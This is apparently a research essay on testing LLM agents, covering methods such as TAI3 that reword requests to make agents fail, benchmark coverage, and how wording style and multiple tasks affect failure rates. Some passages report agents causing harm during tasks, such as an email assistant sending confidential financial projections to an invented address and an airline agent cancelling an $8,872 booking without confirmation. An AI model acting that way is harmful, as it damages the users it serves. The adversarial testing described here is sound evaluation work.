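TAI3 first has a model write a simple seed request for the class, which might be "Give Tom access to the front door tomorrow." The agent should respond by asking for the hours. The request doesn't mention this expected behavior, but TAI3 later uses it to check the agent's response.

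A model then rewords the seed to make it more confusing, for example as "Tom's coming tomorrow to look at the boiler, so make sure he can get in." The rewording must keep the user's intent. A version that added "from nine to five" would belong to a different class, and a second model check should discard it.

Running an agent is slow, so TAI3 ranks the rewordings before trying any of them. A small language model, phi4-mini, reads each one and estimates how likely it would be to arrive at a description of what the user wants. If the description consists of the tokens (words or parts of words) t₁ to tₘ, the score of a rewording is

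log P(t₁ | rewording) + log P(t₂ | rewording, t₁) + … + log P(tₘ | rewording, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Suppose the description has three tokens. A clear rewording might give them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, for a score of −0.43 with natural logarithms. A confusing one might give 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6, for a score of −2.2. The second would go to the agent first, on the assumption that a request that confuses the small model is more likely to confuse the agent too.

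In the experiments, TAI3 wrote 15 rewordings and ran the five with the lowest scores. When a rewording causes an error, TAI3 stores a one-sentence description of the trick it used, such as replacing an exact date with a relative one. It files these tricks by parameter type and by group, and retrieves the three most relevant as suggestions for rewording later requests.

When a user asked for a guest to have access "tomorrow", an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, opened the lock to the guest for the whole day without asking about the hours. The agent made two other errors with the same tool. When a user wanted a guest to have access every week, which the lock does not support, the agent granted permanent access. When a user asked for one hour at 10:00 the next morning, it entered the date February 29, 2022, which does not exist.

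Those two are plainly errors, but "tomorrow" is less clear, because some people who say it do mean all day. Asking is safer for a lock, but the tool's description does not include that rule, so the tester has to supply it. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in tests that another automatic method had written. Between 22 and 36 percent of those tests expected behavior that the agent's instructions, tools and knowledge base did not define. Most of these relied on general conversational manners, such as asking for a missing value.

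In its rewording step, TAI3 searches a class for the request most likely to make the agent fail, in line with Kaner's idea of the best representative, rather than picking one at random. This is a good way to find errors, but the results are weak evidence of how often an agent fails on typical requests from the class.

### What the experiment compared

Feng and colleagues tested agents with 80 tool functions and 233 parameters in five domains: finance, healthcare, smart homes, logistics and office work. They sent the agent at most five queries per class. Their main measure was the share of classes in which at least one query caused an error.

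The baseline was a simpler loop that sent the agent a reworded request. If the agent handled it correctly, the rewording model generated an explanation of why and then a new rewording. The baseline also used five queries per class. The table gives averages over the five domains, with the baseline first and TAI3 second.

| Model running the agent | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified |
|---|---|---|---|
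| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.9% → 73.6% | 60.5% → 65.5% | 60.5% → 68.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% → 63.2% | 54.8% → 61.9% | 58.2% → 64.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.4% → 62.4% | 48.3% → 53.7% | 54.6% → 59.9% |

TAI3 did better in all 45 combinations of model, group and domain, by between 0.7 and 19.5 percentage points. Such a consistent lead is unlikely to be luck, though many of the individual gaps are tiny. For example, the scores of 61.0 and 63.4 percent for valid logistics requests to the GPT-4o-mini agent appear to represent 25 and 26 classes.

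Most of the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 41, 47, 54, 41 and 50, which add up to 233. The experiment therefore seems to have tested about 700 classes, one per parameter in each group, rather than every finer class the method can produce.

The shares are less alarming than they look, because they are shares of classes rather than requests, and because a model had deliberately made the requests confusing. If every reworded request had the same independent one-in-six chance of failing, 60 percent of classes would produce an error within five tries.

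TAI3 also needed up to 12 percent fewer queries than the baseline to reach the first failure, with the largest reduction on underspecified requests. That figure includes only queries to the agent, not the work of writing, checking and ranking the rewordings, though that work matters less when the agent is expensive to run.

Both methods worked within the same classes, so the difference between them measures the effect of searching for a good wording, not whether the classes themselves help. When Feng and colleagues added only the ranking step to the baseline, the share of valid classes with an error rose from 55.6 to 60.8 percent. Adding only the memory of earlier tricks raised it to 58.3 percent, and adding both raised it to 63.5 percent.

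The study's random baseline also draws its inputs only from within the classes. From the same 15 rewordings of a seed, the researchers ran either five chosen at random or the five that the small model ranked highest for risk. The ranked ones exposed errors in more classes.

Testing the partition would need a different experiment. About 700 classes with five queries each make roughly 3,500 queries. A researcher could run the same number of requests drawn at random from real usage, or from a pool written by someone who hadn't seen the classes, and compare the failures. Either both sets or neither would have to be reworded.

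The models are also far behind those in use at the end of 2026. Feng and colleagues tested some stronger ones, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and found errors in all of them, though in fewer classes than in large open models such as Llama-3.3-70B. Tests written by a small model still exposed errors in these larger ones. However, all of them date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for current agents.

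### How many of the classes existing benchmarks cover

A set of classes can also show what a benchmark leaves out. Feng and colleagues looked at nine agent benchmarks, chose the two most relevant to users' intent, Agent-SafetyBench and ToolEmu, and sorted the values in their tasks into classes. The published percentages for 12 tools from each benchmark imply the following counts.

| Classes with at least one test | Valid | Invalid | Underspecified | All |
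|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 13 of 67 | 5 of 54 | 2 of 13 | 20 of 134 |
| ToolEmu | 10 of 51 | 0 of 63 | about 22 of 29 | about 32 of 143 |

The benchmarks therefore cover about 15 and 22 percent of the classes. ToolEmu covers missing information well but has no invalid values for these tools. It also has very few tests per tool, usually one.

More tests do not necessarily cover more classes. In Agent-SafetyBench, 60 test cases for sending email cover 4 of 35 classes, and 100 cases for finding an element on a web page cover 1 of 6. Many of these cases must differ in ways the parameters do not capture, as expected in a benchmark designed to test safety.

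An uncovered class is a gap only if agents fail there in ways that matter. The same researchers designed the classes and measured the coverage, and they used a model to set the boundaries between classes. Some uncovered classes are probably like the date with slashes, which an agent can easily correct. The fact that ToolEmu contains no invalid values is harder to dismiss, because the agents in the main experiment made errors in about half or more of the invalid classes.

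### Classes that no single parameter describes

An agent can fill in every parameter correctly and still do the wrong thing. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*. In one, a user asked an airline agent to cancel a business-class trip for two and gave a reason. The agent immediately canceled the $8,872 booking without asking for confirmation, so the user's next message, which withdrew the request, came too late. In another, a telecom agent resumed a suspended line although the customer had an overdue bill of $425. The reservation and the phone line were both real, so classes based on whether identifiers are valid would not single out either failure.

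Some failures depend on a sequence of tool calls. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), some of whom also developed TAI3, gave a model a list of tools and had it work out which sequences of calls a real user might trigger and where each could go wrong. An agent might silently choose between two people with the same name, act on an outdated value, or fail to check that an action took effect. Their tool, SafeAudit, generated 20 tests for each of 25 such patterns, varying the user's role and how much authority the user had delegated.

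The researchers also measured coverage differently. For each test in an existing benchmark, a model wrote a safety rule that would prevent the failure. The researchers reduced these rules to a small set and added them to the agent's instructions one by one, discarding each SafeAudit test that no longer caused unsafe behavior. Across three benchmarks and 12 environments, more than 20 percent of SafeAudit's tests still caused unsafe behavior after the last rule was added, which means they covered failures the benchmarks had missed.

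SafeAudit comes closer than TAI3 to testing whether classes help, because in one baseline a model wrote unsafe scenarios directly, without first listing sequences of tool calls. Both methods produced 500 tests, and SafeAudit found more unsafe behavior that the rules did not prevent. However, the baseline did not sample randomly from usage or from a fixed pool, and the main experiments again used small models from 2024, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

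Company policies are another source of classes. *EDGEGEN* (Abichandani, Chong and colleagues, 2026) takes up to five rules from an agent's policy and considers every combination of rules that a request might challenge. Five rules give 2^5 = 32 combinations, including the one in which the request challenges none. A model removes contradictory combinations, and another component searches the database for records that fit the rest. In one resulting task, a customer wants to exchange a delivered water bottle for a hoodie. The store's policy forbids exchanges between product types, so the agent must refuse.

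Abichandani and colleagues use these tasks mainly as training data. Training on them improved the average progress of most of the tested models on an airline benchmark, but the test set had only ten tasks. They do not compare how many failures their tasks find with how many randomly chosen tasks would find. Microsoft's Agent-Pex also starts from written rules. It extracts them from an agent's instructions and past runs, then inverts them to produce tests designed to make the agent break the rules.

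Requests that no tool can fulfill also need their own class. The test set of *System 1 agents* (2026), a study of a method for fast local agents, contains 1,645 complete requests, 174 that omit a required value, and 307 that no available tool covers. For requests with omitted values, the oracle is unusually strict, and the agent passes only if it lists exactly the missing values. This rule is easy to automate and avoids arguments about whether a clarifying question was sensible.

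Finally, the class of a request can change even if its wording does not. The banking agent that Lin, Yu and colleagues tested in *AdaT²* may raise a card's daily withdrawal limit only once in 24 hours. If it grants an increase in the morning, it must refuse an identical request that afternoon. A tester therefore has to control the records the agent uses as well as the text of the request.

### Agents whose tool calls are hidden

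TAI3 requires access to an agent's tool calls to check whether the values match the user's intent. Many commercial agents show only their replies or on-screen actions. Feng and colleagues manually tried some of their reworded requests on two such products. One, the email assistant Proxy AI, was supposed to reply to a colleague's message with confidential financial projections. Instead, it wrote a new email and sent the figures to an address it had made up.

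Software can do this automatically by watching the screen. *SpecOps* (Ahmed, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses separate model-driven components to write a test, prepare the files or emails it needs, operate the agent and inspect the result. It found 164 genuine bugs in five real products, for less than $0.73 per test. It starts from descriptions of features, such as replying to an email, so it lacks the systematic list of classes that tool parameters provide.

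A tester can also derive classes from conversations with the agent. AgentEval, the tester in *Mining Workflow Graphs*, first holds 12 to 16 exploratory conversations with an agent. A model labels each reply with an activity, such as asking for confirmation, and AgentEval links activities that follow one another to form a map of how the agent works. It then writes tests that disturb the conversation around each activity, for example by asking for the details of a reservation before anyone has said which one.

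The AgentEval study tested four customer-service agents that used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 2026 model, so it is better evidence about recent agents than the TAI3 experiment. One of its baselines drew a random turn from the exploratory conversations and asked a model to write a test that disturbed the conversation at that turn. Another baseline gave the model the conversations without a target.

The table compares the methods over five repetitions, each limited to 50 tests per agent. A boundary here is a point where the agent must check something before continuing. The last column counts the test runs in which the researchers confirmed by hand an error by the agent.

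| Where the tests aimed | Distinct boundaries per agent, on average | Runs with a confirmed error, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each activity on the map | 42 | 43 |
| Random turns in the conversations | 32 | 39 |
| No target, conversations only | 37 | 32 |
| No target, conversations and a summary of the map | 38 | 21 |

Targeting each activity covered clearly more boundaries than targeting random turns, but it produced hardly any more confirmed errors. The random tests repeated one another more often, so their 39 runs may contain fewer different errors. Even so, the result suggests that the number of classes covered is not a reliable measure of failures found.

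*AdaT²*, from the same group, replaces the map with statements about the agent's rules, which a model extracts from replies such as a refusal that explains the policy. It then combines each statement with instructions for changing the test. An instruction to leave out a required input, for example, is one way to recover TAI3's underspecified classes without seeing the tools. In one experiment, 126 statements and 91 instructions gave 11,466 pairs. The program could try at most 400, so it learned during the run which instructions tended to produce usable tests.

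On the same four kinds of agent, AdaT² wrote 1,176 tests, and a human reviewer confirmed an error by the agent in 12 runs, or 1 percent. AgentEval's 350 tests led to 6 confirmed errors, or 1.7 percent. These error counts are too small to rank the methods by failures per test. Both rates are far below those in the TAI3 experiment, but they cannot be compared directly with them, because TAI3 had five attempts per class and chose its wordings to cause errors. AdaT² instead favors instructions whose tests the agent passes, because a failed test is often badly written.

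The researchers also inserted faults by rewriting parts of the agents' policies. AdaT² detected 12 of 16 such faults, AgentEval detected 7, and a third set of tests, which a model wrote directly from the conversations, also detected 7. But AdaT² used more than three times as many tests as AgentEval, so the comparison does not show which approach would detect more faults with the same number of tests.

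A tester who sees only the conversation will miss some failures. When Lin, Yu and colleagues inserted faults into agents to evaluate AgentEval, it detected an average of 28 out of 32 changes to the agents' policies but only 17 out of 29 defects in their tools. Sometimes the agent worked out the right value despite the defective tool, so its reply contained no error. More worryingly, a tool could change the amount of a refund without the agent's reply showing it. Inspecting the records afterwards, where possible, is therefore worthwhile even if the agent's tool calls remain hidden.

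## Dividing requests by technical or conversational wording

Two requests can call for the same tool with the same values and still use very different words. Dividing requests by wording helps only if the agent fails more often on one kind of wording than another. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that slang and a casual tone make little difference to agents, but that hinting at a request instead of stating it can double the failure rate.

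### What counts as wording style

Wording style is everything about a request that can vary without changing the sender's aim or the facts in the message. It includes vocabulary, sentence form, how directly the sender states the request, slang, fillers and typing errors. The table shows a request to the IT-support agent with one of these features changed at a time.

| Feature changed | Request |
|---|---|
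| None | Reset the Active Directory password for account jmeyer. |
| Vocabulary | Reset the work login password for account jmeyer. |
| Sentence form | Could you reset the Active Directory password for account jmeyer? |
| Directness | Account jmeyer needs a new Active Directory password. |
| Slang | reset the active directory pw for account jmeyer pls, thx |
| Fillers | Sorry, it's been one of those mornings. So, um, reset the Active Directory password for account jmeyer, and then I'm getting coffee. |
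| Typing errors | Resset the Active Direcotry pasword for acount jmeyer. |

Technical requests tend to combine specialist vocabulary with short commands, while conversational ones tend to contain questions, hints, slang and fillers. A request can also mix the two styles, as in "My SSD is dying, please help". A tester who changes every feature at once may learn that the agent fails more often on conversational requests, but not which features are responsible.

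Changing a request's style can easily change its content. In the vocabulary row, "work login" can replace "Active Directory" only if jmeyer has a single work login. The row with typing errors keeps the account name spelled correctly because a misspelled name might belong to someone else.

Even the two complete password requests among the eight classes differ slightly in content. The conversational one includes "My username is jmeyer", so the agent learns that the account belongs to the sender. An agent that resets only the sender's own password could rightly treat the two requests differently.

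### Keeping the content fixed

Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, had a language model rewrite requests to email assistants in ten styles, arranged in pairs such as direct and indirect. A program then checked that each rewrite kept every number and protected detail. A second model judged whether both versions made exactly the same request, so that a correct response to one would also be correct for the other. Other checks tested whether the rewrite had the intended style and, for some styles, whether a person could plausibly have typed it.

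These checks matter most for indirect requests. In one set of 90 email tasks, only 64 indirect rewrites passed. Most of the others failed because the rewriting model, in hiding what the sender wanted done, also dropped the detail that identified the record to change.

A rewriting model can also correct an error in a request by accident. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) rewrites medical answers in styles from textbook to colloquial, and instructs its checking model to reject any rewrite that turns a wrong answer into a right one. Agent testers need the same rule, since a rewrite that changes February 30 to February 28 would no longer test an invalid date.

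Starting from a complete technical request and making it conversational is safer than doing the reverse. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) notes that informal text often omits subjects and context, so a model that makes it formal has to guess them. But some technical terms have no plain equivalent. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), which compares technical and plain medical questions, left out five of 368 topics because their terms, such as "fragile X syndrome", either had stayed the same or could not be simplified without losing accuracy.

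Rewrites may also sound less natural than real requests. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), human raters gave rewritten prompts 3.84 out of 5 for realism and real ones 4.37. Having a model play the user doesn't solve this by itself. The simulated users in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) were polite 99.84 percent of the time, so a tester who wants curt or rambling requests has to ask the model for them.

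Another easy check is to ask someone who has not seen the original request to fill in the tool's parameters from each rewrite. If they cannot arrive at the same values, the content has changed.

### What happens when only the wording changes

Chen, Dutt and colleagues tested the rewrites on three sets of tasks. One has 400 questions about emails in an archive. The other two, which require tools, are 50 conversations from the ToolTalk benchmark and 90 email tasks from the WorkBench benchmark. The table gives the failure rates of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the original wording (p < 0.05).

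| Wording | Email questions | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.2% | 47.3% | 9.3% |
| Casual | 8.2% | 51.3% | 9.6% |
| Formal | 8.2% | 63.2%* | 21.5%* |
| Indirect | 10.5%* | 70.1%* | 20.0%* |
| Verbose | 10.2%* | 52.0% | 11.1% |
| Emotional | 6.3% | 56.0% | 17.8%* |
| Ungrammatical | 8.8% | 56.7%* | 13.3% |

Casual requests had no significant effect on any of the three sets. Formal requests reduced the performance of agents that used tools far more than casual ones did. Two other models gave similar results on ToolTalk. Indirect wording raised the failure rate by 20 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini and 14 for Kimi-K2.6, while casual wording raised it by 6 and 3 points, neither of which was significant.

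The smaller differences in the table deserve little weight. Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons with this model without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance alone would produce about two significant results. Concise wording, which they intended as a neutral control, also raised the ToolTalk failure rate by 9 points. The increases of 14 and 22 points for formal and indirect requests are much harder to dismiss.

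Agents mostly failed on these requests by leaving out tool calls. On ToolTalk, they made fewer of the required calls but did not make more wrong calls. On WorkBench, the share of tasks in which the agent called no tool rose from 0.4 to 12.2 percent with formal wording, which accounts for almost all of the increase in failures.

The instructions for formal rewriting may explain part of the loss from formal wording. They suggest openings such as "I wanted to check" and "Could you please confirm", which suit a question but can make a command sound like an inquiry. If the rewritten WorkBench commands had such openings, an agent might reply instead of acting, and part of the loss would come from indirectness. Grammar alone does not explain the loss, because the original main verb kept its role in 15 percent of formal WorkBench rewrites and 14 percent of verbose ones, yet the verbose rewrites caused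 no significant loss.

The choice of oracle also affects the result. WorkBench's oracle checks the final state of the records, and by that measure casual wording was harmless. But the overlap between the agent's calls and the reference calls fell by 15 points, so an oracle that compared calls would have shown a large effect.

The failure can also come from the search method rather than the language model. When the email assistant found messages with a keyword search, verbose requests lowered its accuracy by 26 points, because the extra words pushed the right email out of the top five results. With a search method that learns which words matter, accuracy fell by 3 points.

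### Politeness, typing errors and dialect

Ordinary politeness in a prompt hardly affects accuracy. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered 84.8 percent of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly when the prompts were very rude and 80.8 percent when they were very polite. A larger study, also called *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), repeated the test with ten runs and reported 82.6 percent for very rude prompts and 82.2 percent for very polite ones.

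They also tested four models on 570 exam questions. Accuracy on the polite and rude versions differed by at most 1.3 points in any model. Only extreme tones had large effects, and not in every model. Threats lowered the accuracy of GPT-5-nano by 11 points but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 1 point. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (2025) found effects of 2 to 3 points in some comparisons with GPT and Llama models. All these experiments used exam questions, so they provide little evidence about whether a rude request changes which tool an agent calls.

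Medical studies found larger effects in older models. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, changed the wording of about 200 patient messages and asked GPT-4 and three other models whether the patient should manage at home. Models sometimes change their advice when they receive the same message twice, so the researchers subtracted that rate from the rate of change after rewording. Colorful language, with exclamations and words like "really", changed the advice in a further 13 percent of cases, uncertain language in 10 percent, typing errors in 7 percent and all-lowercase text in 6 percent.

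Overall accuracy did not change on these messages, but the models more often told patients to stay at home when they needed care. On a separate set of 1,333 clinical cases, typing errors and lowercase text each lowered diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) also found that typing errors reduce performance, in large models as well as small ones. The casual requests in *Lost in the Request* had no capital letters and many abbreviations, but they did not significantly reduce performance. Newer models may therefore be less affected by careless typing, although the tasks differed.

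Uncertain wording may change a request's content as well as its style. A patient who says they "possibly" have chest pain gives a doctor weaker evidence than one who says they have it. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, addressed this by showing similar rewrites to 36 medical students. The students' decisions were more stable than the models', which suggests the models overreacted to the style. However, the students agreed only moderately with one another even on the original cases.

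Dialect can matter more than a casual tone. Chen, Dutt and colleagues used a program to add grammatical features of four varieties of English to the requests, as often as its rules allowed. All four varieties raised the failure rate on email questions by 3 to 4 points. On ToolTalk, Indian English raised it by 15 points, while Black South African English did not raise it.

These rewrites are a deliberate worst case, but there is also evidence from real users. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), agents completed 50.6 percent of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 11.2 percentage points fewer for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The participants wrote their own messages, so the two groups may have differed in the information they gave the agents as well as in their wording.

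### Style or missing information

Conversational requests could fail more often because of their style, or because people who write that way leave out more of the information the agent needs. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations using only a log of real requests.

Suppose the support agent fails on 5 percent of complete requests and 30 percent of partial ones, whatever their style. If 80 percent of technical requests are complete but only 40 percent of conversational ones are, the agent fails on 10 percent of technical requests and 20 percent of conversational ones. Style seems to double the failure rate although it has no effect. The whole gap comes from the difference in completeness multiplied by the effect of missing information:

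(0.80 − 0.40) × (30 − 5) = 10 percentage points

To tell whether failures depend on wording or on missing information, a tester has to compare requests that contain the same information. One way is to write each complete request in both technical and conversational language and compare the failure rates, then remove the same detail from both versions and compare again. The tester should put the two styles in separate classes if their failure rates still differ, and otherwise divide requests by completeness.

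Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Substance Beats Style*, studied prompts that 80 beginning programmers had written for a code-writing model. They replaced the words the students used for 12 programming concepts and left the rest of each prompt unchanged. Correcting the terms did not reliably improve the results. Some wrong terms made the results worse, mainly when they had another technical meaning, such as "set" used for a list.

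Missing facts appeared to matter much more than technical vocabulary. The students' final prompts succeeded 86 percent of the time when they contained every necessary fact, and 40 percent of the time when at least one was missing. The researchers did not remove the facts themselves, so part of this gap may exist because students left out more facts on harder problems. The study also tested old code-writing models, so its results are only indirect evidence that technical vocabulary is unimportant to agents.

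The evidence suggests that indirect wording makes agents less successful, but how much is uncertain. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) treats indirectness and missing information as separate changes to a request. But the overall drop it reports, from 98 to 77 percent success across seven models, combines results for both changes with results for distracting and contradictory requests.

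The clearest result comes from the email questions in *Lost in the Request*. All 400 indirect rewrites passed the content checks, yet GPT-5.6-terra gave 13 more wrong answers to them than to the original wording. The effects on tool use are larger but less certain. On ToolTalk, 17 percent of the indirect messages failed the check for unchanged intent. On WorkBench, the published comparison counts all 90 tasks, although 26 of the rewrites had failed the checks. If the agent received those 26 rewrites, missing details caused some of the extra failures. If it received the original wording instead, the true effect is larger than the published one.

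### When the division is worth its tests

At the WorkBench failure rates, a tester who splits 100 tests equally between the original and casual wording finds about 9.5 failures on average. Random sampling from usage finds between 9.3 and 9.6, depending on the share of casual requests, so dividing the tests this way makes almost no difference.

Splitting 100 tests between the original and indirect wording finds 14.7 failures. This is worthwhile if 10 percent of real requests are indirect, because 100 random tests from usage find only 10.4. If 60 percent are indirect, random sampling finds 15.7, so splitting the tests has no advantage.

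A tester who can run only a few tests should therefore divide requests by whether they state the task or only hint at it, rather than by whether they sound technical or conversational. Other features of style deserve separate classes when there is a specific reason to think they matter, such as long messages for an agent that relies on keyword search, or dialect for an agent that must serve different groups equally well.

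These tests also take little extra work once a tester has a set of complete requests, because the correct outcome stays the same when only the wording changes, so the existing oracle still works. Running each task in both versions prevents differences in task difficulty from obscuring the effect of wording. The tester should save the rewrites, as *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) does with its patient narratives, because the model that wrote them may change and later produce different ones.

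## Dividing requests by number of tasks and amount of context

A request with several tasks gives an agent several chances to fail, so the agent should fail on it more often than on a request with one task, even if no task becomes harder. Missing information instead changes what the agent ought to do.

### Separate tasks, chains and conditions

A request to the IT-support agent can grow in three ways.

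| What the request contains | Example |
|---|---|
| Separate tasks | Reset the password for account jmeyer and book a repair for LT-4471, Tuesday 10:00. |
| A chain | Find out which laptop jmeyer has, then book a repair for it, Tuesday 10:00. |
| One task with many conditions | Book a repair for LT-4471 on Tuesday, before noon, in the Leeds office, with a loan laptop that has a German keyboard. |

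The eight-class partition counts a request as compound if it contains separate tasks or a chain of tasks. It counts a request with one task and many conditions as single, although that request may be harder than two short tasks.

An oracle can score separate tasks one by one, since an agent may reset the right password and still book the wrong repair. When each task depends on the one before, an agent that looks up the wrong laptop will also book a repair for it, so scoring each step counts one error twice. When a request sets several conditions on the same action, a booking that ignores one of them may be useless to the sender.

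Most experiments vary the number of conditions, because a program can check them easily. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, explicitly excludes chains. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, leave multi-step procedures to future work. Both papers therefore provide only indirect evidence about compound requests to an agent.

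### What independent errors predict

If a request has n parts and the agent succeeds on each independently with probability p, it succeeds on all of them with probability pⁿ. When p is 95 percent, this probability is 90 percent for two parts, 77 percent for five and 60 percent for ten.

The same formula works for a chain if p is the chance that a step succeeds when it gets the right input from the previous step. An agent that notices and repairs an early mistake can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

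A result above the baseline means that failures tend to occur together. For example, an agent that misreads a whole message will fail on everything in it. If all five parts always succeed or fail together, the agent completes 95 percent of the requests.

A success rate well below the baseline means that the parts fail more often when combined in one request than when given alone. Suppose a request has five parts, each with a failure rate of 5 percent. Even if no two parts ever failed in the same request, at most 25 percent of requests would fail, and the success rate would be 75 percent, only slightly below the baseline of 77 percent. If the agent completes only 60 percent, some parts must have become harder.

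Only that kind of shortfall shows a tester something that single-task tests would miss. At the baseline, a request with five tasks has a 23 percent chance of exposing a failure, the same as five separate requests with one task each. The compound request may still be cheaper to run, but the tester could have found the same failures with single-task requests.

### Experiments with up to twelve conditions

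Harada and colleagues took 216 writing tasks and varied the number of instructions added to each from one to ten. The instructions included using a required keyword and avoiding commas, and a program checked whether the model followed each one.

They then tried to predict how often six models would follow all the instructions. For ten instructions, multiplying the success rates of each instruction given alone produced an average error of 34 percentage points, compared with 2 points when using the success rates of the same instructions given together. So the models' failures on different instructions were close to independent, but the models followed each instruction less often when it came with nine others.

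Sometimes failures may come from a particular combination of instructions rather than their number. In a second experiment, on writing code, Gemini 1.5 Pro kept lines below a maximum length 99 percent of the time when that was the only style rule, and 20 percent of the time when there were five other rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 97 to 2 percent. One of the other rules required a license notice, and the models may have copied its text in lines that were over the limit. A tester who looked only at the number of rules would blame that number, although removing the license rule might prevent most of the failures.

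These models date from 2024. Vasileva tested 15 models, most of them newer, on requests with one to twelve conditions. There were 36 kinds of condition, including an exact number of paragraphs and a letter the text must avoid. GPT-5.5 did best. It met a single condition 98.4 percent of the time, but each of six conditions only 85.8 percent of the time, and each of twelve 53 percent of the time.

GPT-5.5 met 98.4 percent of conditions given singly and 85.8 percent of conditions given together. If failures were independent, it would meet all of six conditions in 91 percent of responses at the first rate (0.984^6) and in 40 percent at the second (0.858^6). It actually met all six in at least 50 percent of responses, but with seven conditions the figure fell below 50 percent. Adding conditions therefore made each one harder to meet, and the failures clustered to some extent in the same responses.

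Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent, because the average correlation between two conditions was only 0.067. But six conditions form 15 pairs, so even a weak correlation adds up. Some of the correlation arises because a text with the wrong number of sentences fails every condition that depends on the sentence count. Refusals and responses cut off by a length limit can also fail many conditions at once. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its output limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, so a tester should check that the limit didn't cut off the agent's response before attributing failures to the number of tasks.

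Five attempts at the same request raised the chance of at least one fully correct response by only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because the models tended to repeat their mistakes. After a compound request fails, a tester will probably learn more from trying a new one than from rerunning the failed one.

### Hundreds of instructions

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, tested much larger numbers of instructions. They asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words to include, the best model used 68 percent of them.

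The models' accuracy declined in three ways. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were nearly perfect up to about 150 words and then became less accurate. GPT-4.1 declined steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout lost most of their accuracy early and then leveled off at 7 to 15 percent. The most common error was leaving a word out altogether, much as the agents in the wording experiments failed mainly by leaving out tool calls.

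These limits are already out of date. In May 2026, Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI systems, reported a repeat of the test in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year*. The new models included all 500 words, so Arize made the test longer. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750, while GPT-5.5 still included 99 percent of 5,000.

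The same GPT-5.5 met seven of Vasileva's conditions together less than half the time. Part of the gap comes from scoring, since a report that includes 99 percent of 5,000 required words still lacks 50 and would fail an all-or-nothing test. The conditions also differ, because a required word can go almost anywhere, while an exact word count constrains the whole text. With eight or more conditions, models in Vasileva's experiment still avoided a forbidden word 87 percent of the time, but compliance fell fastest for conditions that involved counting or ordering.

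The number of conditions is therefore a poor measure of difficulty unless the conditions are all of the same kind. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, tried to isolate the effect of number by using only one kind of rule, an instruction to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could handle 37 or 38 such rules before its accuracy fell below 95 percent. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19.

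*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules in a prompt from 10 to 160, along with their format and position. According to Kutomanov, all five models broke at least one rule in practically every answer once a prompt had 80, however the rules were presented.

### Evidence closer to agents

Agents often work under long instructions from the company that runs them, in addition to the user's request. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected such instructions from real applications and found that performance generally declined as the instructions grew longer or contained more conditions. Kutomanov reports that even the best model followed all the conditions in fewer than 30 percent of cases. Vasileva cites a 2026 benchmark for using tools under many constraints, on which no model completed more than 20 percent of tasks when it had to respect every constraint.

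Both results show that long lists of conditions are hard for agents, but not how much of the difficulty comes from the number of conditions. The same problem affects *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 220 tasks on English and Korean websites. *EVIDENT* counted a task as a grounded success only if the agent completed it, saw the necessary information on the website, and made no important claim that this information did not support. The rate of grounded success fell from 43.2 percent on the easiest tasks to 33.8 percent on the hardest.

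A task gained one difficulty point if it required at least four pieces of evidence and another if the request was longer than 170 characters, so the comparison mixes the number of conditions with the length of the request. The drop is also no larger than independent errors would produce. If an agent completes 43.2 percent of tasks with three equally hard conditions, adding a fourth would lower that to about 33 percent.

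Some evidence suggests that tasks can interfere with one another. Vasileva describes a 2026 study by Lv and colleagues in which performance fell from 60 to 48 percent as the number of subtasks grew. The models paid attention to parts of the request that were irrelevant to the current step, and directing their attention to the relevant part recovered 6 to 10 points. Kutomanov describes another 2026 study, by Mittal, in which a requirement about the form of an answer lowered one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93 to 27 percent.

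The simplest way to look for interference in a support agent is to run each task alone and then run the tasks together. If the agent resets 95 percent of passwords when that is the only task, but 85 percent when the message also asks for a repair, compound requests should have their own class. The tester should score each task separately, because an overall pass or fail would not show which task had become harder.

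### Two, five or ten tasks

A single class for all compound requests is too coarse if their failure rates vary widely. Suppose each task succeeds independently 95 percent of the time, and that 90 percent of compound requests contain two tasks and 10 percent contain ten. Requests with two tasks fail about 10 percent of the time and those with ten fail about 40 percent, while the class as a whole fails 12.8 percent of the time, so neither kind of request represents the class well.

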